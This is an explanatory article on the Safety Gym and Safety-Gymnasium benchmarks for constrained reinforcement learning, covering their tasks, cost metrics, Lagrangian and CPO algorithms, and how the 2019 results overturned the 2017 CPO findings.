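# Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium as evidence about constrained reinforcement-learning algorithms

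## What the two suites ask of an agent and how they score it

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are collections of simulated robot tasks for testing reinforcement-learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ordinary test environments report little besides this reward, but these two also report a cost, a separate number that goes up whenever the robot does something the designers count as unsafe, such as driving into a danger area or knocking into a fragile object. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, and a group at Peking University published its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. The suites have since become the usual benchmarks for constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping cost under a limit.

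Both suites test which algorithms can learn a task while satisfying safety constraints, during training as well as after it. Safety during training matters because an agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes along the way. OpenAI's announcement of the first suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first it may flail at random and could hit people working nearby. In a simulator, such mistakes hurt nobody. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that some problems, especially those involving people, would prove too hard to simulate well, and that developers would then train agents directly in the real world.

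Researchers use the suites to compare several families of algorithms. Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for cost from the agent's reward and raise the penalty while the agent is over the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves a small constrained problem at every update, so that the updated agent should still meet the limit. Projection methods first update the agent to improve reward, then move it back towards behaviour that meets the limit.

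### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

All of these algorithms address the same formal problem, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward at each step. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold. The feasible set contains the policies that keep each expected cost at or below its threshold, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected reward.

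Ray and colleagues used a simple version with one cost and plain totals over an episode, which is a single attempt of fixed length. Write rₜ and cₜ for the reward and cost at step t, T for the last step, and E for the average over the episodes that a policy would produce. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, the highest average cost per episode that counts as safe.

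A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for unsafe events from the reward and train an ordinary agent. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and the designer who set the fine in advance finds this out only afterwards. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues write that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing.

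*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, also defends the use of a threshold. It argues that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, marked by the limit d, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. This is a substantive assumption, and it affects how the scores discussed below treat an agent that is already under the limit.

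The Safety Gym comparison constrained only the average cost, C(π), but the CMDP framework also allows other constraints. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. Another constraint limits the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. A state-wise constraint has to hold at each state separately.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the CMDP slightly differently. It multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor just below 1, and sums these costs over an infinite horizon. Its tables, though, compare the undiscounted cost of an episode with the limit, as the 2019 paper did. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, an agent that is unsafe in a steady 2.5% of steps has a discounted cost of 2.5, but an episode cost of 25 over 1,000 steps. A limit of 25 therefore has the meaning used in the tables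 only when it applies to the undiscounted sum.

### Robots, tasks and clutter in Safety Gym

Each Safety Gym environment places one robot on a floor among scattered objects and gives it one task. Point, the simplest robot, moves in a plane and has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so even driving straight requires coordinating the two driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so the agent must learn to walk as well as navigate.

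The tasks are Goal, Button and Push. In Goal the robot travels to a target circle, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push it pushes a box into a target circle. After each success a new target appears, the rest of the layout stays the same, and the episode continues until time runs out. The agent earns reward for reaching a target and smaller amounts for getting closer to one, so it does not have to find its first success by chance.

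Five kinds of object can make behaviour unsafe:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter. They offer no physical resistance, so nothing stops it from driving straight through.
- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile things, and the robot should neither touch nor move them.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Gremlins are objects that keep moving, so the robot has to stay out of their path.
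- Buttons become unsafe in the Button task when they are not the one currently lit.

The robot has sensors for its own motion and a simplified form of lidar in which each sensor responds to only one kind of object. The agent therefore receives information about hazards and vases on separate channels.

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks, and each of the nine combinations comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is used for debugging. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and level 2 has many, so these two levels provide 18 constrained environments. Level 1 of Goal also contains one vase, and level 1 of Push one pillar, that the robot can hit without incurring a cost. The *Task Example* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, shows the Goal case in code, with eight hazards that incur a cost and one vase whose constraint is switched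 off.

Safety Gym shuffles object positions at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues wanted to rule out agents that succeed by memorising one path, a weakness they saw in earlier test suites. An agent that does well has learned something about avoiding clutter in general, at least for clutter drawn from the same distribution. The suite has no separate set of test layouts, although Ray and colleagues note that users could easily make one.

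The cost signal is deliberately crude. At each step the environment checks for every kind of unsafe interaction that carries a constraint, and sets the total cost to 1 if at least one has occurred and 0 otherwise. According to the notes in ALF, a software library that can load the Safety Gym tasks, every positive cost becomes 1, and so does the total if any component is positive. A robot that stands in a hazard while pushing a vase therefore incurs the same cost as one that only clips the edge of the hazard. The software also reports each kind of cost separately, but the standard comparison uses the single total. Ji and colleagues object that this discards information, since sending a vase flying and barely nudging it incur the same cost. Their objection is part of a wider dispute about hand-designed costs.

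### What Safety-Gymnasium kept and added

Safety-Gymnasium kept Point, Car and Doggo, the three tasks and the same kinds of clutter. It retuned the physical models of Point and Car, which had tended to oscillate, and added two robots: Racecar, which steers much like a real car, and Ant, a four-legged robot common in other simulation research.

The new tasks test a different kind of safety. In the velocity tasks, a simulated body, such as Ant or a two-legged walker, earns more reward the faster it moves and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which its speed exceeds a limit. The agent has no obstacles to perceive and only has to limit its own speed. In the circle tasks, the agent earns reward for moving quickly around a circle centred on the origin and incurs cost wherever its horizontal position x satisfies |x| > x_lim. Part of the highest-reward route lies in the forbidden zone, so a safe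 agent cannot follow the full circle. There is also a run task, in which the robot starts with a random heading and crosses to the far side of the map.

Ji and colleagues also built tasks in which the agent works from camera images alone, in scenes such as a construction site and a racetrack. Other tasks divide one body among several agents, each controlling some of the limbs. In another group, two simulated robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and a cost is incurred whenever certain finger joints leave a permitted range. The costs that Ji and colleagues define for speed, circle position and finger angle are again 0 or 1.

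Much of the reason for building Safety-Gymnasium was practical. Safety Gym reached its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through a Python package called mujoco-py, which stopped receiving updates after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly. It also fixes one of the original lidar modes, which could not detect low-lying objects, though Safety Gym did not use that mode by default. Each step now returns the cost separately from the reward, as the Safety-Gymnasium documentation shows, whereas Safety Gym put the cost in a dictionary of extra information. OpenAI's code is now archived, according to SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai*. The newer package does not support Python 3.11, according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms.

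The "PointGoal1" tasks in a 2020 paper and a 2024 paper are similar but may not be identical, because the two suites have slightly different physics. Absolute scores therefore do not carry over safely from one suite to the other.

### Three measures and two ways of normalising them

Ray and colleagues leave the cost limit to the system's designer; nothing in the environments determines it. In their own experiments, they set d = 25 for all 18 constrained environments, both sparse and dense. Ji and colleagues used the same limit. Every episode in the 2019 comparison lasts 1,000 steps regardless of collisions, so the limit permits unsafe contact in 25/1,000 = 2.5% of steps.

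The percentage depends on the episode length. Goal episodes in the newer suite also end at 1,000 steps, but according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, Circle episodes end at 500, where the same limit of 25 would permit cost on 5% of steps. That figure may not apply to the published scores. Ji and colleagues report average episode costs above 800 on two of the Circle tasks for an agent trained without constraints, which is impossible in 500 steps if each step adds a cost of 0 or 1. Their runs may have used longer episodes than the documentation describes, or counted cost in another way.

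Ray and colleagues track three quantities. The first two describe the policy as it stands at a given point in training, and usually at the end: the average return R, which is the total reward per episode, and the average cost C. The third covers the whole history of a run:

cost rate ρ = (all cost incurred during training) / (all steps taken during training)

With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the average training episode meets the limit when ρ is at most 0.025.

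Suppose that two agents both finish with an average cost of 20, but one averaged 20 throughout training while the other averaged 100 for the first half and 20 for the second. Their final costs are the same, but their cost rates are 0.02 and 0.06, and only the first agent is below the target. Even the target allows many unsafe steps. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps in the 2019 comparison, so a run exactly on target contains 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo agents trained for 100 million steps, so the equivalent figure is 2.5 million.

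"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" calls the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". The paper uses it because it counts every unsafe step, including those in episodes that stayed under the limit, and the paper holds that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. Cost rate also allows rough comparison between runs of unequal length, although a very long run can dilute a bad start. The paper concedes that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, even though the steady one is clearly preferable.

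"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced Safety Gym, ranks every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet it after equal training, one dominates if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Many pairs remain unranked, since one agent may have both the higher return and the higher cost rate. The rule is also slightly at odds with the idea of a saturation point, because it gives no credit for a final cost far below the limit of 25 but does reward a lower cost rate.

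Rewards on different tasks come in different units, so an average over environments needs a common scale. Ray and colleagues took theirs from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that they ran with no information about cost. Write R_PPO, C_PPO and ρ_PPO for its results at the end of training in a given environment. The normalised scores are:

normalised return = R / R_PPO

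normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C_PPO − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶ to prevent division by zero

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ_PPO

PPO itself therefore scores 1 on return and cost rate in every environment, and 1 on violation wherever it exceeds the cost limit. A good constrained algorithm has a violation of about 0, a low cost rate and as high a return as possible. Returns above 1 are possible, but a safe agent may not be able to reach 1, because PPO may have earned its reward by driving through hazards.

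The normalised violation score divides an agent's cost above the limit by PPO's cost above the limit, so the same overshoot scores lower where PPO's cost is higher. With a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 35 is ten over. Its score is 10/40 = 0.25 in an environment where PPO has a cost of 65, but 10/200 = 0.05 where PPO has a cost of 225. An average over many environments therefore gives less weight to the same overshoot in environments where careless behaviour is more dangerous.

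Ji and colleagues also divide return by PPO's, but they divide cost by the limit. The agent in this example would have a cost score of 35/25 = 1.4 in both environments, and anything up to 1 counts as safe. This makes costs easier to read and preserves the difference between an agent with a cost of 5 and one with a cost of 24, which the older formula scores as zero in both cases. Dividing by PPO's return can still give misleading scores when PPO does badly. On one pushing task, PPO's average return was only 0.82, so a constrained algorithm with a return of 4.35 scored 5.30. The newer paper's performance tables cover trained policies and have no column for cost rate. A separate chart shows how often cost strayed from the limit during training.

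### What an average of 25 leaves open

Return, cost and cost rate together distinguish agents that reward alone would not. A robot that stands still far from any hazard has no cost and no return, while one that drives straight through the clutter has a lot of both. An agent that became safe only late in training has a low final cost but a high cost rate.

Agents that behave very differently can also have the same average cost. Suppose two agents each run for 40 episodes of 1,000 steps. One has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode. The other has no cost in 39 episodes and is unsafe at every step of the remaining one. Both have a total cost of 1,000 and an average of 25, so both count as safe. If whole training runs consisted of such episodes, the cost rates would match too. The second agent is an extreme case, but a robot that stalls inside a hazard early in an episode comes close to it.

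The score also leaves out timing within an episode. A cost of 25 might come from 25 brief contacts or from 25 consecutive steps in a danger zone. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that long violations do more harm than a few occasional ones and proposes Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps to distinguish them. This measure divides the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then takes the largest value in the batch. The table reports it for the 40 episodes, alongside the average cost of the worst episode in 40, the kind of quantity a worst-case constraint would limit.

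| Pattern over 40 episodes | Average cost | Cost rate | Cost of the worst episode | Longest unsafe run, as a share of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 separate unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 0.025 | 25 | 0.001 |
| One unbroken stretch of 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 0.025 | 25 | 0.025 |
| 39 clean episodes, one unsafe throughout | 25 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 1 |

The 0/1 signal also discards information that no reanalysis of the same numbers can recover. When the environment records a 1, the total doesn't show whether the robot grazed a hazard, hit a gremlin at speed or did both at once.

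Rare bad episodes also make the average cost hard to estimate from a short test. The agent with one disastrous episode in 40 has a true average cost of 25. If its episodes are independent, a ten-episode test will miss the disaster with probability (39/40)¹⁰, or about 78%, and the measured average will be zero. In the other 22% of tests, the measured average will be 100 or more, at least four times the limit.

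## 2017: multiplier methods and Constrained Policy Optimization

Many of the algorithms compared on the two suites build on Lagrangian methods or on CPO, both of which are older than Safety Gym. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO and reported that it kept simulated robots near their cost limits throughout training, while a Lagrangian method did not. The first Safety Gym comparison, in 2019, had the opposite result.

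### The Lagrangian method and its multiplier

Papers on these methods usually write J_R for a policy's expected reward and J_C for its expected cost, the quantities called R(π) and C(π) above. A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with one that has no cost constraint:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The minimum over λ enforces the constraint. If a policy's cost is above d, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers the expression without bound, so that policy can never be the best. If its cost is below d, the minimum is at λ = 0, and the expression equals the policy's reward. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

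No algorithm can compute that minimum for every possible policy. Training instead takes small steps, as Ray and colleagues describe, changing the policy to raise the expression and λ to lower it. At any moment, λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. With λ = 2, one more unsafe step raises the expression only if it adds more than two units of reward.

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, shows that PPO needs little change to become a Lagrangian method. PPO makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it leads to more reward than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The Lagrangian version estimates separate advantages for reward, A_R, and cost, A_C, and replaces the ordinary advantage with (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ). The weights on reward and cost always add up to 1.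 At λ = 0 only reward counts, and at λ = 3 reward has a weight of a quarter and cost three quarters.

After a batch of episodes, the algorithm compares their average cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a learning rate that the user chooses. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.02 and λ starts at 0. The table uses made-up costs for an agent that is harmless while it can barely move, then learns a fast route through the hazards.

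| Update | Average episode cost | η(J_C − d) | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −0.1 | 0 (the floor) |
| 2 | 75 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 65 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 45 | +0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 15 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Cost peaks at update 2, but λ keeps rising until update 4 because every batch above the limit adds to it. By update 5, cost is ten below the limit, but λ is twice its value just after the peak in cost. The agent now gives up reward for safety that the limit does not require. Once enough low-cost batches have brought λ down, cost can climb again. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is η times the sum of all past gaps between cost and limit, so it depends more on the history of the run than on the agent's current behaviour. PID updates, introduced in 2020, damp these swings.

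Actual settings are of a similar size. In the documentation for SafePO, another library, *Lagrangian Methods* starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035 and uses the example of an episode cost of 50 against a limit of 25. The formula above would raise λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876 in one update. Library code may not use that formula directly, though, since OmniSafe lets users choose the optimiser for λ. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step, would move λ by about 0.035 on the first update whether the cost was 26 or 260. Two programs with the same stated learning rate can therefore enforce the limit at very different speeds.

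OmniSafe lists overshoot among the method's known problems and describes the method as sensitive to its settings. Different tasks need different values for the starting λ and the learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, the agent may exceed the limit.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the method ensures safety once the policy has converged but does not guarantee that the policies the agent uses during training are safe. Careful tuning does not remove this more basic weakness.

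### How CPO chooses an update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy in the sequence to meet the limit, including the early ones. Ideally, each update would select the policy with the highest reward among those close to the current one whose cost is at most d. But the algorithm only has data from the current policy, and estimating another policy's cost from that data is hard.

CPO therefore uses an approximation. If the current policy π_k costs J_C(π_k), the estimated cost of a nearby policy π is:

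J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The average uses actions a that the new policy would choose, but states s that the current policy visits. The estimate therefore doesn't account for the new policy visiting somewhat different states. The error is small if the two policies are close, so CPO sets a small cap δ on their average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. The policies within this cap make up the trust region. CPO takes this idea from TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

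Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that, in theory, never breaks the limit or reduces reward if the starting policy is safe. It penalises any policy change in both the reward and cost estimates, by enough to cover the worst possible error in those estimates. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the penalties are large and the steps might be very small. CPO replaces the penalties with the trust region, which allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

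A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters, so even this version is too expensive to solve directly. CPO simplifies it again. Write x for the change in the parameters, g for the gradient of the reward estimate, b for the gradient of the cost estimate and c = J_C(π_k) − d for the amount by which the current policy is over the limit. H is a matrix that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters move. The problem becomes:

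maximise gᵀx

subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the policy parameters, and the cap on policy change as a quadratic one. The trust region is then an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a plane that may cut through it.

CPO solves the dual problem instead of searching over thousands of parameters. With one cost, the dual has only two unknowns, a multiplier κ for the trust region and a multiplier ν for the cost limit, and Achiam and colleagues give a formula for both. The proposed change to the parameters is x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/κ, where the products with H⁻¹ are computed by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that avoids inverting the matrix. The multiplier ν sets how heavily cost counts against reward, like λ in a Lagrangian method, but CPO calculates it from scratch at each update, so it has no learning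 rate and carries over nothing from earlier violations.

A policy with two parameters is enough to show the possible cases. Let the limit be 25, g = (1, 1) and b = (100, 0), so that both parameters affect reward but only the first affects cost. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so the length of x is at most 0.1.

| Current cost | Price ν | Change x | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward |
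|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | (0.071, 0.071) | 17.1 | +0.141 |
| 24 | 0.009 | (0.010, 0.099) | 25 | +0.109 |
| 30 | 0.016 | (−0.050, 0.087) | 25 | +0.037 |
| 40 | none | (−0.100, 0) | 30 | −0.100 |

At a cost of 10, no step of the permitted length can reach the limit, so CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At 24 and 30, the plane intersects the trust region. CPO moves the first parameter only as far as the limit allows at 24 or requires at 30, and uses the rest of the step to gain reward. At 40, the largest permitted step lowers the predicted cost only to 30, so the problem has no solution.

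In that last case CPO takes a recovery step:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

CPO's recovery step ignores reward and moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest. CPO needs this step because its approximations are imperfect, so an earlier update may have left the policy well over the limit.

CPO then runs a line search on every proposed change, including recovery steps. It checks the change using the estimates from before the straight-line simplification and shrinks it until the estimated cost and KL divergence are acceptable. These checks use only episodes that the old policy collected, so the new policy's true cost can be measured only when the agent runs it to gather the next batch. Later projection and first-order methods, such as PCPO and FOCOPS, compute the update differently.

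### What the bound on violations guarantees

For an update that solves the trust-region problem exactly, Achiam and colleagues prove an upper limit on the discounted cost of the next policy:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε measures how much the new policy's choices could change future cost in the state where the difference is largest. If ε is 1, the new policy's actions in that state lead, on average, to one more or one fewer unsafe step (after discounting) than the old policy's.

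With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. That is about fourteen times the most an agent could incur, since a cost of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted total of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The 2017 experiments used the same δ but a γ of 0.995, for which the permitted excess is about 5,600 and the maximum total is 200.

Smaller values of ε or δ would tighten the bound, but they would have to be very small. The usual limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.5. At that limit, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, ε would have to be below about 0.07 for the bound to rule out an agent that was unsafe all the time. The excess falls only with the square root of δ, so making δ 100 times smaller makes the excess ten times smaller. To keep the excess under 2.5 with ε = 1, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 300,000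 times smaller than the value in use.

For a given ε, the permitted excess shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller, which is a sound reason to keep δ low. The excess also doesn't accumulate over a long run, because each update aims at d itself, whatever the previous policy's cost. But the proof covers only updates for which a solution exists, which leaves out recovery steps. It also bounds only the average cost, not the cost of the worst episode.

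The proof also assumes exact values for costs and advantages, which CPO estimates from a finite batch of episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis to a different kind of constraint, acknowledges that its own bound has the same two weaknesses as CPO's: it loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ also shrinks, and it leaves out estimation error. The 2017 abstract's phrase "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" therefore seems too strong for the settings used in the experiments, and the evidence that CPO keeps agents near the limit has to come from experimental results.

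### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather. Circle has the same kind of reward and cost as the Safety-Gymnasium circle tasks described earlier. The circle has a radius of 15 for the simplest robot and 10 for the others, and the cost-free strip extends 2.5 or 3 units on either side of the center. There are no walls, so the agent learns of the boundary only through the cost. In Gather, the agent gets a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb.

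The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. Achiam and colleagues trained each robot on each task, except the humanoid on Gather. They repeated each experiment with several random seeds, which set the random choices in a run.

| Environment | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps collected per update | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
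| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

The limits differ a good deal in meaning. In Point-Gather, 0.1 amounts to roughly one bomb in every ten episodes.

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method that uses the multiplier update described above. They gave PDO the same trust region and line search as CPO, and both algorithms take steps of the form H⁻¹(g − νb) times a scaling factor. The two differ in where ν comes from, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of the multiplier. They also ran plain TRPO to check that the highest-reward behaviour broke the limits, which it did.

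CPO approximately satisfied the limit in all five environments, and in the two with the point robot its cost followed the limit almost exactly. PDO usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but its cost went too far over or under during training. In Ant-Circle, the ant could not run properly until around update 350, and its cost was acceptable. Once it learned to run, cost rose sharply because the multiplier lagged behind. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the point environments. This kept cost under the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

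Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with fixed penalties. On Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty weight of 1 collected reward but incurred very high constraint costs, while agents trained with a weight of 5 stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. This result supports the case that Ray and colleagues later made against fixed penalties. It is weaker evidence for CPO over Lagrangian methods, which also adjust the weight during training.

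The comparison between CPO and PDO is weaker than the learning curves suggest, partly because of what the curves measure. In every environment except Point-Gather, the algorithms constrained a padded cost, and the curves comparing them show this cost. It is the true cost plus a term for the probability of entering an unsafe state in the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a small neural network trained alongside the policy. The extra term is never negative, so an agent at the limit on padded cost is at or below it on true cost, and CPO may have kept to the limit a little better than the curves show. PDO's true cost may also be lower than its curves show, and some of the height of its spikes could come from the predictor.

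In a separate test on the two ant environments, Achiam and colleagues measured true cost with and without the padding. They found that the padding almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and that CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it. The padding is part of the experimental setup, not the core algorithm, and Ray and colleagues left it out when they ran CPO on Safety Gym.

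PDO's performance also depends on its learning rate. Achiam and colleagues tried only 0.001 and 0.01, and reported results for 0.01, which did better. Another value, or one chosen for each environment, might have narrowed the gap. CPO doesn't require this choice, but it also needed tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to give distant consequences less weight when estimating cost advantages. Without that change, the estimated cost gradient was far too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps.

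The 2017 comparison also lacked a total count of unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues describe it as a qualitative comparison of expected-cost curves, in which the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit was judged better. This approach can identify a large difference, such as the one on Ant-Circle, but it doesn't measure how much harm either algorithm would have done over a whole run.

*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), a doctoral thesis written after the Safety Gym results, presents the same experiments more cautiously. It adds the qualification "in these experiments" to the claim that CPO generally enforced constraints better than PDO, and a new passage says that the story "is complicated and merits further analysis". It also drops the 2017 paper's remark that CPO removes the need to select a learning rate for the multiplier.

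## 2019: the first Safety Gym comparison

The results that made Joshua Achiam more cautious about CPO were published with Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues ran CPO and two Lagrangian methods in all 18 constrained environments. The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the cost limit, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment. Achiam, a joint first author of the 2019 paper, was contradicting his own result from the 2017 paper, on which he was lead author. In its announcement, OpenAI called the results preliminary and described Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO".

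### Five algorithms in 18 environments

Ray and colleagues compared PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. They included plain PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, to check that an agent would not avoid the hazards just by learning to do the task well. If it did, the environments would not test constraints.

Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm in each environment with three random seeds, for a total of 270 training runs. The cost limit was 25. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, with 30 episodes per update, and Doggo agents trained for 100 million steps, with 60 episodes per update. They tuned the settings by hand until each class of algorithm performed reasonably, and they warn that the scores do not show the best any of the algorithms could do.

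The table gives the scores at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments and three seeds.

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO's violation of 0.593 means that its final policies exceeded the cost limit by, on average, 59% of the amount that PPO's did. In a hypothetical environment where PPO had a cost of 125, or 100 over the limit of 25, an agent with this score would have a cost of about 84, more than three times the limit. The same conversion gives about 27.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 26.8 for TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO's actual costs differ between environments, and according to the copy of Safety Gym's README on Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI published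 them with the code.

An algorithm that holds cost at the limit of 25 on average will still score a little above zero, because the violation score cannot fall below zero and runs that finish slightly under the limit do not offset runs that finish slightly over it. Ray and colleagues ask only that the average violation be zero to within noise, and 0.018 and 0.026 plausibly meet that standard.

CPO did respond to the constraint. TRPO, the algorithm it modifies, had a violation of 1.132, and CPO removed about half of that excess cost. CPO also had more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, although an agent that ignores part of the constraint has an easier task. The cost rates show that CPO was also less safe than the Lagrangian methods earlier in training. Over whole runs, it had about 65% as many unsafe steps as PPO, while the Lagrangian methods had about a quarter as many.

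### Which part of the 2017 result it reversed

The Safety Gym results clearly contradict the 2017 claim by Achiam and colleagues that CPO kept cost close to the limit. They provide less evidence about the other 2017 finding, that a Lagrangian method strayed from the limit during training but usually met it by the end.

The violation score covers only the end of training. Both Lagrangian methods also did much better than CPO on cost rate, which covers the whole run, but cost can still swing widely during a run with a good cost rate. Achiam later reported such swings in his own Safety Gym experiments with ordinary Lagrangian methods, and they prompted his work on PID control. The 2017 criticism of Lagrangian methods was therefore still partly right, even though CPO did not solve the problem in these environments.

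### Why CPO broke the limit

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the Safety Gym environments are harder than those in earlier tests. In his thesis, Achiam argues more specifically that CPO correctly constrained its estimate of the next policy's cost, so the estimate itself was probably wrong. The published curves show return, cost and cost rate but not the estimate, so readers cannot check this argument.

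A made-up example shows how such errors could keep CPO above the limit. Suppose each update is meant to remove all of the excess cost but removes only a tenth of it, because the estimate exaggerates the effect of the change. Suppose the part of the update that improves reward also adds five units of cost that the estimate leaves out. Cost then settles at 50 above the limit, where each update removes five units and adds five. A Lagrangian method with equally poor estimates would instead keep raising λ for as long as the measured cost was above 25, putting more and more weight on cost. The steady overshoot should then disappear, provided the estimated cost gradient points in roughly the right direction.

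This would explain why Lagrangian methods could tolerate errors that CPO could not. But the two sets of experiments differed in more than task difficulty.

| | 2017 experiments | 2019 Safety Gym comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit per episode | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Steps per episode | 15 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes per update | roughly 50 to 3,300 | 30 or 60 |
| Units in the policy's two hidden layers | 64 and 32 | 256 and 256 |
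| Predictor of unsafe states | yes, except in Point-Gather | no |
| Seeds | 5 or 10 | 3 |

The missing predictor, which padded the cost in 2017, may help explain CPO's overshoot in Safety Gym. It gave CPO a safety margin and, as Achiam and colleagues note, smoothed out a sparse cost signal. CPO had come close to the limit without it in the two ant environments, so its absence seems unlikely to account for an overshoot as large as the one in Safety Gym. Smoothing could matter more, though, when hazards appear in new places every episode. Ray and colleagues gave the Lagrangian methods no predictor either, so its absence can explain the ranking only if CPO depends on it more.

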